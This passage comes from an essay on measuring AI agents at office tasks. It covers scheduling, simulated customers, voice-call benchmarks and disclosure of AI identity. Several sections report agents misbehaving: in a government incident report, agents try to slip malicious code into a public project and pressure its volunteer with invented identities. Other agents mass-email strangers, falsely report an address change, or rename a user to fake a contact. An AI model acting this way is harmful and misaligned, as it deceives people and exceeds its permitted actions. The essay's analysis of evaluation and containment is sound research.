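Li and colleagues were mainly interested in how people phrase their requests. They had a language model play different kinds of user and rewrite each task in that user's words. Average completion across nine AI models fell from 0.689 to 0.441. Modrák's request, which leaves out the year and the measure, is closer to the rewritten tasks than to the originals. In 45% of the live-web attempts that scored worse after the rewording, the agent's final reply didn't match the outcome, so someone who asks for mortality data should probably open the file before using it.

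### Sites that block automated visitors

Some websites prohibit automated access in their terms of use or block it with technical barriers. A common barrier is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. A bettor asked about such sites in the Manifold thread, which shows no answer.

Benchmark designers usually keep CAPTCHAs and other bot detection out of their tests. *WebArena* (2023) gives CAPTCHAs as one reason for building its own websites, and Garg and colleagues deliberately left bot detection out of their replicas. Li and colleagues kept 38 live tasks and dropped 12 because the site blocked automated access or didn't load. They dropped at most five others, so those 12 were between 22% and 24% of the live candidates. That is a large share to leave out of a claim about computer tasks in general, even if some of the 12 were ordinary loading failures.

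The argument for counting such tasks against the AI is that if a worker can get the table and the agent can't, the employer still has to pay someone to do it. Ngo's forecast also made no exception for tasks where a website's owner objects. If site owners respond to better agents by closing more of the web, excluding barred tasks would shrink the set of tasks that count. The claim that AI matches people would then become easier to satisfy even as agents got less done.

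On the other hand, a ban reflects the site's policy and is very little evidence of what the agent can do. The same agent would pass one day and fail the next if the site's owner changed a setting. People can be barred from data too, such as survey records that only registered researchers may use, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lack the skill to use it. If a test scores every barred task as a failure, developers also have a reason to build agents that ignore the owner's wishes. A model might well be able to solve a CAPTCHA, but that wouldn't give it permission to enter the site.

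I think the second argument is right about AI's ability and the first is right about replacing workers. A barred task should lower an estimate of how much of a person's job AI can take over today, but not an estimate of what AI can do. This is a reason to count barred tasks separately.

Whether a ban matters often depends on how the task is worded. The UN's open table can answer a request for mortality data for Cambodia, so an agent that meets a closed site should look for another source, as a sensible worker would. If the request is for individual survey records, an open table isn't enough, and the agent should say which step requires the researcher to apply themselves. It has then arguably done everything it was allowed to do.

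## Scheduling and other work that depends on other people

Modrák's first task, using email to schedule a meeting with A, B and C, is harder to test than a search for data because colleagues can change their answers. Someone can accept a meeting in the morning and back out after lunch, whereas a website that blocks an agent will usually block it the same way the next day.

### Arranging one meeting

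Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange the meeting for either Tuesday at 14:00 or Wednesday at 9:00.

1. The agent writes to all three people. A and B can make either time, and C accepts Tuesday.
2. The agent puts a provisional hold on Tuesday in everyone's calendar.
3. C writes again to withdraw from Tuesday and offer Wednesday.
4. The agent checks that A and B can still make Wednesday, deletes the hold and sends all three an invitation.

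A program can then check that there is one event, on Wednesday at 9:00, with three attendees, and that the Tuesday hold is gone.

A calendar puzzle would give the solver everyone's free times at the start, and the answer would be the times they share. With T for Tuesday and W for Wednesday, the first replies give {T, W} ∩ {T, W} ∩ {T} = {T}. After C's second message, the answer is {T, W} ∩ {T, W} ∩ {W} = {W}. Both puzzles are easy. In the email version, the agent also has to find out when people are free, work out that C's second message replaces her first, and remove the hold it has already placed on Tuesday. An agent that adds the Wednesday meeting but forgets the hold has solved both puzzles, but three people still have an hour blocked unnecessarily on Tuesday.

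The check detects a forgotten hold but misses other mistakes. An agent would pass even if it moved the meeting without asking A and B again, sent C five reminders in an hour, or misread C's first reply and booked Wednesday by accident.

Scheduling tests differ in how much coordination with other people they include. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), the tool for booking a meeting takes a date, a time and a topic but no attendees, so booking a meeting amounts to adding a calendar entry. One task is complete when the calendar shows a review at 9:00 on 1 January. *EmailBench* (2026) is closer to office work. Its 206 scenarios use an invented set of emails, contacts and calendars, and arranging a meeting from an email thread can require finding the messages, identifying the participants, checking when they are free and creating the event. A program checks the final state, and a language model grades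 the work against a rubric written for that scenario.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) separates solving a scheduling problem from gathering the information needed to solve it. In 108 of its scheduling scenarios, everyone states their availability at the start. In another 108, people have private constraints that the agent can learn only by asking. The agent succeeds if the final time works for everyone who must attend. It only has to report a time and a list of names, so the test doesn't cover keeping track of tentative holds on a calendar.

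C's change of mind is more like the problem in *CalBench* (2026), where meetings arrive one after another and the calendars already contain commitments. The calendars are private, so agents have to communicate to reach agreement. They also have to keep their commitments consistent and minimize disruption, measured against the best schedule that someone who could see every calendar would find.

In *PiSAs* (2026), a coordinating agent writes to each attendee, and an AI assistant replies on the attendee's behalf. If people start leaving their scheduling to assistants like these, a program that plays an attendee's assistant could be quite realistic. But we would still learn little from it about scheduling with a colleague who reads the message herself and forgets to answer.

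### How simulated counterparts work

A simulated counterpart is a program, usually a language model, that plays a customer, colleague or other person in a test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses one to test customer-service agents on 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has the company's policy, and tools for reading and changing its database. A language model plays the customer, using an instruction that describes who the customer is and what they want. The agent can't see this instruction, and the simulated customer can't see how the agent uses its tools, so they have to exchange information through conversation.

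In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very terse. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the right outcome is to return the bottle and exchange nothing.

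Yao and colleagues score the task as r = r_action × r_output, where each part is 0 or 1. The first part is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, in which the bottle's return is the only change. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that processes the right return but never mentions 41.64 scores 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the check is incomplete, because an agent can score 1 even if it made the return without asking Mei to confirm it.

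This kind of check works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times to find and remove ambiguities in the customers' instructions. A test designer could remove the ambiguity in C by instructing the model to accept Tuesday and then withdraw. But if the model were free to decide whether to withdraw, there would be two correct calendars, and the check would have to allow for both.

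Mei also wants the agent to succeed, since it is her own return. She isn't strictly a third party, because she set the task. B may have no interest in the meeting.

TheAgentCompany, another benchmark from 2024, did include third parties. It placed agents in a simulated software company, where they could message colleagues played by language models. The best agent at launch completed about 24% of 175 tasks. In one failure, the agent asked a colleague whom it should speak to next, received a name and finished without contacting that person. In another, it couldn't find the right person in the company chat, so it renamed another user to match. The models are almost two years old, so these results are more useful as examples of what can go wrong than as evidence about current agents.

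Sometimes the user has information that the agent needs. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 201 phone tasks, 22.4% of which required asking the user a question. For example, the user asks the agent to email "Hello" to Kevin, but Kevin's address isn't on the phone. The agent should ask a simulated user, whose instructions contain the address, rather than invent one. The best system completed 51.7% of all tasks when the benchmark came out in December 2025. Most models that operated the phone without a separate planning system scored below 10% on the tasks that required asking.

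Kevin's missing address is an obvious gap, but some decisions come up only once the work is under way. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) covers these decisions. It tests a go-between, called Jarvis, that watches an agent work and decides when to interrupt the user, who is played by a language model with a fixed private profile. With GPT-5.6 Sol as Jarvis, Claude Opus 4.8's average score on 20 tasks rose from 59.0 to 83.1 out of 100, with an average of only 0.7 questions per task. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also the working agent, the score rose by just 4.9 points.

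The gain for Claude is large, but the comparison overstates Jarvis's contribution. Without Jarvis, the agent had no way to reach the user after the first request, so the gain reflects both how well Jarvis asks questions and the value of being able to ask at all. The simulated user is also always available to answer, while a real manager might not be.

### Scores on the newer tests

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in τ-bench and 35% of the airline tasks. Flawed tasks may have caused some of the failures. Sierra, where Yao and colleagues built the benchmark, has since corrected tasks in which the expected action was wrong or the instructions were ambiguous, partly in response to an audit by Amazon. For similar reasons, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* uses a curated subset of the 50 airline tasks.

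A successor, τ²-bench, gives the customer tools as well. In its telecom tasks, the agent has to guide a customer through fixing a fault that neither could fix alone. Kong and colleagues describe a significant drop in performance on such tasks when τ²-bench appeared in 2025, but the drop has since mostly disappeared. *Tau2 Telecom*, an LLM Stats page that collects scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

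Agents do much worse on the banking tasks in Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, where they have to search 698 documents to find the bank's rules. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of these tasks. Three models now score just over 50% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark itself, so its figures may not be exactly comparable with Sierra's.

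When Sierra supplied exactly the documents each banking task required, success rose only to 40%. Sierra concluded that the models had difficulty understanding the rules and carrying out the right steps, a problem that could arise even without a customer. Together with the telecom result, this suggests that conversation with a simulated customer is no longer the main obstacle. Whether that is also true of real customers depends on how realistic the simulation is.

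### Succeeding every time

An average success rate can hide unreliability. If an agent arranges a meeting correctly 80% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds four times in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks such as writing code, where a programmer can test several versions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit scheduling, where booking the right meeting on one of four attempts isn't good enough.

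If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose the agent succeeds in six attempts out of eight. Then pass^4 is C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 15/70, or about 21%. On the same attempts, pass@4 is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any four must include a success.

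You can't work out pass^k from the average alone, because tasks differ in difficulty. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every shop task, it would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, so the model must have handled some tasks almost perfectly and failed others nearly every time. An employer can plan around an agent that always fails at refunds more easily than one that fails at random.

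Pass^k, which counts a task as done only if all k attempts succeed, can magnify differences between agents and people. A human assistant who gets 90% of meetings right would get four in a row right about 66% of the time, while an agent that gets 80% right would do so about 41% of the time. A gap of 10 points on a single attempt becomes a gap of 25. A fair comparison has to put both through the same number of attempts. Researchers often report pass^k for agents alone, which makes agents look unreliable compared with an imagined person who never makes a mistake.

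Repeated attempts don't help much once a task is too complicated. *T1-Bench* (2026) tests agents serving simulated users on tasks that can involve several domains. Both pass@k and pass^k fell as the number of domains rose, with a sharp drop beyond three or four. Arranging a meeting by email requires only a mailbox and a calendar, but organising a trip for three colleagues could easily exceed that number.

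### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer in τ-bench, using the same agent (GPT-5.2) and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models and reached 77.8% with some of them.

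The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. They tended to give all their details in the first message, while a person might just ask for help with a return. They were also more polite and less likely to complain that something was ridiculous.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
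| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined these and other measures into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. In a small trial, they told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, and some features of its messages became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

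I'm less sure that all of the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% reflects how hard people are to serve. The participants were following written instructions about somebody else's order. If one of them forgot to mention that Mei wants the cheapest chair, the agent would fail the automatic check for doing as it was told, because the outcome wouldn't match the answer key. This would help explain why people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. The check also passed some conversations it should have failed, as people judged 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

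Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how often GPT-4o succeeds with real people. They chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers. With Americans, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those it had completed in three runs out of five.

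Part of the first result may be luck, because tasks chosen for failing five times out of five will include some that could have succeeded. Neither error is visible in the overall averages for these tasks, which were 50% in simulation, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. The typical difference at each level of difficulty was about 15 points.

The simulations also represented some people more accurately than others. GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results had an average error of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. On all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o's score ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer, which is enough to change the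 ranking of two competing agents if their developers use different simulators.

Both studies are about customer service, where the customer is waiting for an answer. Neither tested how an agent deals with a colleague who has 200 unread emails. Getting people to reply at all may well be the main difficulty in arranging a meeting, and a test can't measure how well an agent copes with that if the other person is played by a language model that responds every time.

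### People who never agreed to take part

The obvious remedy is to let the agent write to real people, but they may not want to hear from it. AI Village is a project in which AI agents have their own computers and pursue open-ended goals while the public watches. Gizmodo reports that a non-profit called Sage runs it. Around Christmas 2025, the goal was to perform random acts of kindness, so the agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails to well-known programmers. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village's own count, which puts the number of emails in the hundreds. One recipient, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, replied on social media with a string of obscenities. The programmer and writer Simon Willison traced the email to AI Village and worked out from the project's records how it had come about.

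After more complaints, including one from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, the agents began designing a platform that people could opt in to. AI Village also changed its instructions to tell agents not to send unsolicited emails. According to Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI*, the project acknowledged that its agents had only recently begun mass-emailing and that it hadn't dealt with the problem before. An instruction like this helps only if the agent interprets it correctly, so a mail server that delivers only to approved addresses is a much more dependable safeguard.

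The problem was still there in September 2026, when the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from AI agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One agent said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its three rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, to forge documents or get around identity checks, and to lie about being human. The agent seems to have been quite open with Schneier, but none of the rules stopped it from taking up his time.

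A test could reasonably allow such emails. Salespeople, journalists and recruiters write to strangers every day, and Schneier remarks that plenty of humans already send him random security problems. If people don't need permission to do this in an office job, a test that forbids it leaves out real office work. But a person has to spend time on each email, which limits how many they send, while an agent can write 500 with almost no effort. If each recipient spends one minute on theirs, the agent has taken more than eight hours of other people's time.

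I think a good test for the meeting is whether the recipient would expect the same message from a human in that job. Colleagues expect invitations from their manager's assistant, so an agent that writes to A, B and C on the manager's behalf, and says so, imposes very little on them. But if the meeting exists only because a researcher wants to see what the agent does, the colleagues would be spending their time on an experiment, and the researcher should ask them first. The drawback of asking is that people who know they are in an experiment may answer more promptly than they otherwise would.

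### Running a shop and planning a party

Anthropic avoided some of these problems in Project Vend, which it described in June 2025. For about a month, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, so they knew they were dealing with an AI. The suppliers were partly simulated, because emails the model wrote to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the experiment with Anthropic.

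The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into giving them discount codes and free goods, and persuaded it to stock tungsten cubes, which it sold at a loss. A test with simulated customers would probably have missed this behaviour, because the model playing Mei Davis pursues only what her instruction tells it to and wouldn't haggle for fun unless somebody had included that. Real customers also show how an agent's earlier decisions affect the requests it gets later, which a final check can't show. Once one employee had a discount, others asked for the same.

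In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests by the end of the year. The AI would have to find a date that suits the guests of honour, write the invitation and keep track of the replies. It would also order food, a cake and decorations within a budget, allowing for what the guests can't eat. Cotra gave only a 20% chance to a harder version, organising a wedding for 100 guests, which requires negotiating with caterers, photographers and other suppliers.

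An organiser could do nearly all of this at a computer, so the party is a good example of a large task under the broad definition, though it also depends on 20 families, a bakery and a child.

When Planned Obsolescence (2026) graded the forecasts on 13 August 2026, the result for the party was "unclear". Cotra consulted two AI models and got conflicting answers. One answer was that an AI had probably already organised such a party without anyone documenting it, and the other was that the test was probably not yet met. She leaned towards the second, noting that every component seemed to be available but nobody was seeing it happen. She also allowed that an agent might manage the whole party if somebody put more effort into the setup, and spent more on computing, than a child's party would justify. She judged the wedding test clearly far from met, because she would have expected to hear about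 the first wedding that an AI organised from start to finish.

The absence of reports is stronger evidence about weddings than about parties. A couple who let an AI plan their whole wedding would probably tell a journalist, but a parent who did the same for a seven-year-old's birthday might not think it worth mentioning. Settling the question would be fairly easy. Twenty parents who were already planning parties could each hand the planning to an agent and record every time they had to step in. This would place little burden on the guests, who would have been invited anyway.

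### When an agent brings in people by itself

An agent may also involve other people in a task that doesn't need them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered this in July 2026 while testing whether agents could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

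AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to complete a difficult task and kept looking for other ways to do it.

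The figure of 10 in 122 doesn't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its limits. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. Pooling the seven models hides how much they differed. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, about 21% of the 43 in which AISI tested it.

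Researchers therefore can't tell whether a test affects other people just by reading the task. The volunteer wasn't part of the security challenge and couldn't have known it was happening. AISI now wants evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and to monitor agents while they work. It also argues that containment shouldn't rely on the model to stay within its limits. To schedule the meeting, the agent would then use an account that can write only to A, B and C.

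### When a simulation is enough

Whether a simulation can adequately replace the other person depends on what that person contributes. If C's role is to accept Tuesday and then withdraw, a script works as well as a person, and may work better because every agent faces the same change of plan at the same moment. Simulations are also useful for finding bugs and for testing situations that would be unkind or expensive to stage, such as an agent canceling a real customer's flight by mistake.

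Whether a simulator is good enough also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the goal is only to find the better of two agents, the simulator can be too polite, provided that it helps both equally. To check whether it does, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents on the full set of tasks with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that covers each subject and includes easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank in the same order both times, the simulation was probably good enough for ranking them. It still wouldn't justify saying that an agent succeeds with 78% of customers, because the figure with people might be 64%.

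I don't think any of the current simulations is enough to support a claim that AI matches human assistants at arranging meetings, because they leave out whether people reply. A better test would take 100 meetings that a company needs to hold anyway and, with the employees' agreement, randomly assign half to human assistants and half to an agent. The researchers could count how many meetings took place, how many days they took to arrange and how many messages each person had to answer. The human assistants' results would also show how many employees ignore their email whoever sends it.

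## Live voice and video calls

Modrák's third task is to video call his boss while pretending to be in the office. The video call is easier to judge separately from the pretence, so suppose that the AI joins the call and tells everyone it is an AI.

### What a live call demands

An agent arranging a meeting by email can check two calendars and rewrite a clumsy draft before anyone sees it. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) points out that on a call, the gap between one speaker and the next is a fraction of a second. People also talk over each other, pause mid-sentence and say "mm-hmm" without wanting an answer. The agent has to work out whether each sound is a request, an interruption or a remark to someone else in the room, and it can correct a mistake only after everyone on the call has heard it.

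The request may also change while the agent is working on it. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that occur when an agent talks to someone while doing their work in the background. (This Jarvis is not the go-between in JarvisBench.) For example, the caller corrects an order number, but the agent carries out a plan it made before the correction. Or the caller cuts off an answer after three words, and the agent records the whole answer as delivered.

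A shared screen adds to the difficulty because it can change while nobody is speaking. If a colleague moves to the next slide, a comment the agent was about to make may no longer apply.

### Where voice agents lose time

The older design for a voice agent, called a cascade, chains three programs. The first turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and the third program reads the reply aloud. A small turn detector also has to judge when the caller has finished. If these steps run one after another, the silence before the reply lasts

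L = w + r + m + s,

where w is how long the detector waits, r is the time to finish the transcript, m is the language model's time and s is the time to start speaking. With invented values of 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 seconds, the caller waits 1.5 seconds. Developers can overlap some of the steps, but it is risky to shorten the detector's wait. Cutting w to 0.2 seconds reduces the total to 1.1, but the agent will then break in on callers who pause in the middle of an order number. The transcript also loses the tone of voice that might have shown whether they had finished.

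A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, so it doesn't need separate programs for transcription and speech. Uberti and Malkani, who work at OpenAI, explain that earlier models of this kind still had to wait for the turn detector. OpenAI's GPT-Live doesn't have to wait because it is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It decides several times a second whether to talk, listen or stop, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*.

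Hard questions slow a full-duplex model down. GPT-Live passes them to a larger model and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back. With this help, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, compared with 0.7% for OpenAI's previous voice mode, according to The Decoder. But Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model can keep the conversation going only briefly while it waits for a slow answer.

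Full-Duplex-Bench v3 has 100 recordings of real people asking for help that requires several tools. Wang and colleagues list results for all three designs.

| System | Design | Requests completed | Recordings in which it interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech program | Cascade | 45% | 33% |
| GPT-Realtime | Speech-to-speech | 60% | 13.5% |
| Jarvis-Audio | Full-duplex, with a background model | 69% | 7% |

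The systems also use different language models, so the design can't explain the whole difference.

### The same tasks in text and by voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse AI agents perform when they have to talk instead of write. It turns 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench into phone calls with a simulated caller. Success still depends mainly on whether the final database is correct, so the scores can be compared with those from the text version.

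GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% on a clear line with American-accented callers. With background noise, a wider range of accents and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. Identity checks were the main obstacle. The agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't continue. Some failures weren't caused by mishearing. In one call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address when it had changed nothing.

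GPT-5 may be a better model than the ones behind the voice agents, in which case comparing them would exaggerate how much speech lowers scores. Comparing the same language model in writing and in speech is more informative. GPT-4.1 completed 54% of the tasks in writing, while a cascade built around GPT-4.1 scores 31% on the τ-Voice leaderboard, as Wang and colleagues reproduce it. If the two runs were otherwise alike, speech lowered the score by 23 points, more than two-fifths of the written score.

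The best voice scores have risen quickly. The first two in this table come from Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, and the third from the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues reproduced in October 2026.

| Voice agent | Date | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime 1.0 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | April 2026 | 67% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 82% |

GPT-6 Astra's score in speech, the newest, is close to GPT-5's 85% in writing. Because Astra is a much newer model than GPT-5, only a comparison with Astra's own score in writing would show how much speech still lowers performance.

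The score may not be comparable with those of other voice agents either. According to a note in the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, Sierra's default settings for GPT-Live use a differently configured caller and give the voice model extra instructions. Scores also depend on who runs the test. Grok scored 67% on Sierra's leaderboard but 52.1% in Artificial Analysis' results, as reported in *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*.

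The software around the models can matter as much as the models. When Wang and colleagues replaced only the program that coordinates the voice model and the background model, the number of τ-Voice tasks solved rose from 29 to 192. They were testing their own software, and the gains with two other voice models were much smaller, from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33. Still, a low score for one voice agent is weak evidence that its underlying models can't do the tasks.

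### Harder calls and real callers

Agents do less well on the more varied calls in a newer benchmark. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems on 144 scenarios, including banking, healthcare and guiding a pedestrian through a city by voice. The best, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded 49% of the time. GPT-Live wasn't among the five.

The systems misheard about one in six of the credentials that callers spoke, such as names and account numbers. If a caller has to give three, and the errors are independent, the chance that the agent hears all three correctly the first time is 0.83³, or about 57%. The agent can ask the caller to repeat them, as a person would, but this takes time and patience.

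An agent can converse well and still fail at the job. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic scored 0.57 for taking turns at the right time, not far below the best score of 0.65, but it completed only about 1% of the tasks. People can also prefer the less successful agent. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, people talk live with voice agents about errands such as booking a dental appointment. They preferred a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live that succeeded 74.6% of the time to an OpenAI model from August 2025 that succeeded 89.4% of the time.

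The highest success rate in the arena had reached 94.7% by August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This is encouraging because the callers are real, but booking an appointment is much simpler than most of the work in DuplexWorld.

τ-Voice and DuplexWorld both put less time pressure on agents than real calls do, and time pressure is a large part of what makes a call harder than a chat. Their tools respond almost at once, and their simulated callers are more patient than real ones. In DuplexWorld, a slow model doesn't delay anything that happens in the simulated call. Ray and colleagues did measure delay, as the average of the time an agent took to start replying and the time it took to stop when interrupted. This average was between 0.90 and 1.15 seconds for the three agents.

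τ-Voice mainly compares speech with writing, so it can't show whether AI matches human operators, who also mishear names on noisy lines. To show that AI has caught up with call-centre staff, researchers would have to give both the same calls.

### What researchers have measured for live video

All of these scores come from audio. On a video call, the worker may also see the other people, follow a shared screen and be seen. The worker needs a webcam only to be seen.

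Wang and colleagues used video games to test a version of Jarvis that watches a live screen. A teammate might be alive when a player asks whether to attack but dead two seconds later, which makes the advice wrong. The system therefore gives each fact it reads from the screen an expiry time, and drops or cuts off any advice that depends on an expired fact. In recorded sessions, it began answering urgent questions about 2.2 seconds after the player finished asking.

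They also tested whether the system acted at the right time, whether by answering the player, starting background work or commenting on the screen unprompted. It made the right choice in 75 of 96 test episodes, compared with 30 before they trained it for this. This is relevant to meetings, where slides and documents also change without warning. But a game has very different content from an office meeting, and a well-timed comment on a budget is useful only if it is correct.

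GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing, though OpenAI said both would follow. Researchers could measure how much live video adds to the difficulty of office work by repeating the τ-Voice comparison with video. In one version of a task, a colleague could point at a cell in a shared spreadsheet and say "that one looks wrong", and in the other, name the cell aloud. Giving both versions to human workers would show how much of the difficulty is specific to AI.

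### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The test includes live calls but leaves out the webcam. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and the video-calling program Zoom. A judge designs a work experience that lasts several days and doesn't reveal it in advance. The judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback while it takes calls. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

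This deals with several problems raised on Manifold. The training gives both subjects the same chance to learn how a particular company works, so knowledge like Bolin's of his firm's code need not give the human an unfair advantage. The secrecy makes it hard for developers to prepare for particular questions. Several days is long enough for tasks that involve waiting for other people, but Ngo's ten minutes may not be.

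However, one judge's choice of job is a small sample. An AI that takes calls as well as a skilled operator may be bad at bookkeeping, and Ng doesn't specify how many jobs or judges the test needs. He also doesn't specify whether callers know they might be talking to an AI. Telling them would be consistent with his aim of measuring useful work, whereas Turing's original test measured the ability to fool a judge.

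Ng compares the subject to a remote worker with a fully working computer but no webcam. Both the AI and the human subject can watch other people on Zoom and share their own screens. The comparison is fair because neither has a webcam, but the result covers only work that people can do without being seen.

### Whether a webcam and a face are equipment

The broad definition gives no reason to leave out the webcam. Like the microphone, it is part of a computer worker's equipment. Most office laptops have one, and a worker can use it without leaving the desk. An AI can use video too, because ordinary software can send any picture into a call as if it came from a camera, such as a diagram or an openly artificial character.

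A face is different because it belongs to the worker, not the computer. The easiest way to tell whether a task needs one is to imagine that a human worker's webcam breaks just before the call. If she could do the job equally well without it, the task doesn't need a face.

On a **sales call**, customers may trust a seller more if they can see her face, though it isn't essential, since people also sell things by phone. A company could measure the effect by asking randomly chosen salespeople to keep their cameras off. If they sold less, an AI without a face would have to make up for it with better answers or a better price. That wouldn't justify excluding the task. A fair test would count the sales and let the AI's lack of a face lower its score. Reading the customer's expression is a separate skill that requires only the customer's camera.

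In a **design review**, seeing people's faces matters very little. Participants are looking at a drawing, and they need to know which part someone is pointing at and why it might fail. A reviewer could carry on with a broken webcam but would be nearly useless without a view of the shared screen. An AI reviewer therefore needs to receive live video much more than it needs to send video of itself.

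Whether a **job interview** counts as a computer task depends on which side the AI is on. An interviewer with a broken webcam can still ask questions and judge the answers, so an AI could do this as a computer task if it disclosed that it was an AI. Candidates can also be interviewed by phone, which suggests that they don't need to show their faces either. But an AI can't take a candidate's place, even by phone, because the employer wants to know how good the candidate is, and the AI's answers are no evidence of that. If the employer were knowingly choosing an AI agent, the agent could answer for itself, and the interview would be much like Ng's test.

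Modrák's call to his boss has the same two parts. An AI could give the boss a progress report without a camera and without pretending to be Modrák, but Modrák has to show his own face if the boss wants to see that he is at work.

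## Tasks that require passing as a human

The compromise definition excludes tasks that involve "faking a human identity". In the Manifold reply that proposed this exception, it removed one task, Modrák's video call. The phrase could also cover a lot of ordinary email, depending on what counts as faking.

### Five cases

Suppose an agent writes to a colleague, B, about a meeting. Five things might be true of the exchange.

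1. The agent doesn't say that it is an AI. It asks whether B is free on Tuesday and signs off.
2. B mistakes the agent for a human being.
3. The agent claims to be human. B asks whether she is talking to a bot, and it answers no.
4. The agent impersonates Modrák. It says that it is him, though he hasn't given it any authority to do so.
5. The agent acts for Modrák with his authority, because he told it to arrange the meeting.

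Several of these can be true at once. Whether B mistakes the agent for a human depends on B as well as on the agent, so it is a poor basis for a rule. If the agent signs every message "AI assistant" but B never reads signatures and takes it for a human, the agent has still been open with her. An agent that claims to be human has lied even if nobody believes it.

An agent can have the authority to act for someone and still be dishonest about being a program. Modrák can authorise the agent to commit him to Wednesday at 9:00, as he could a human assistant, but he can't decide on B's behalf that she doesn't mind whether she is writing to a person or a program.

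### The video call

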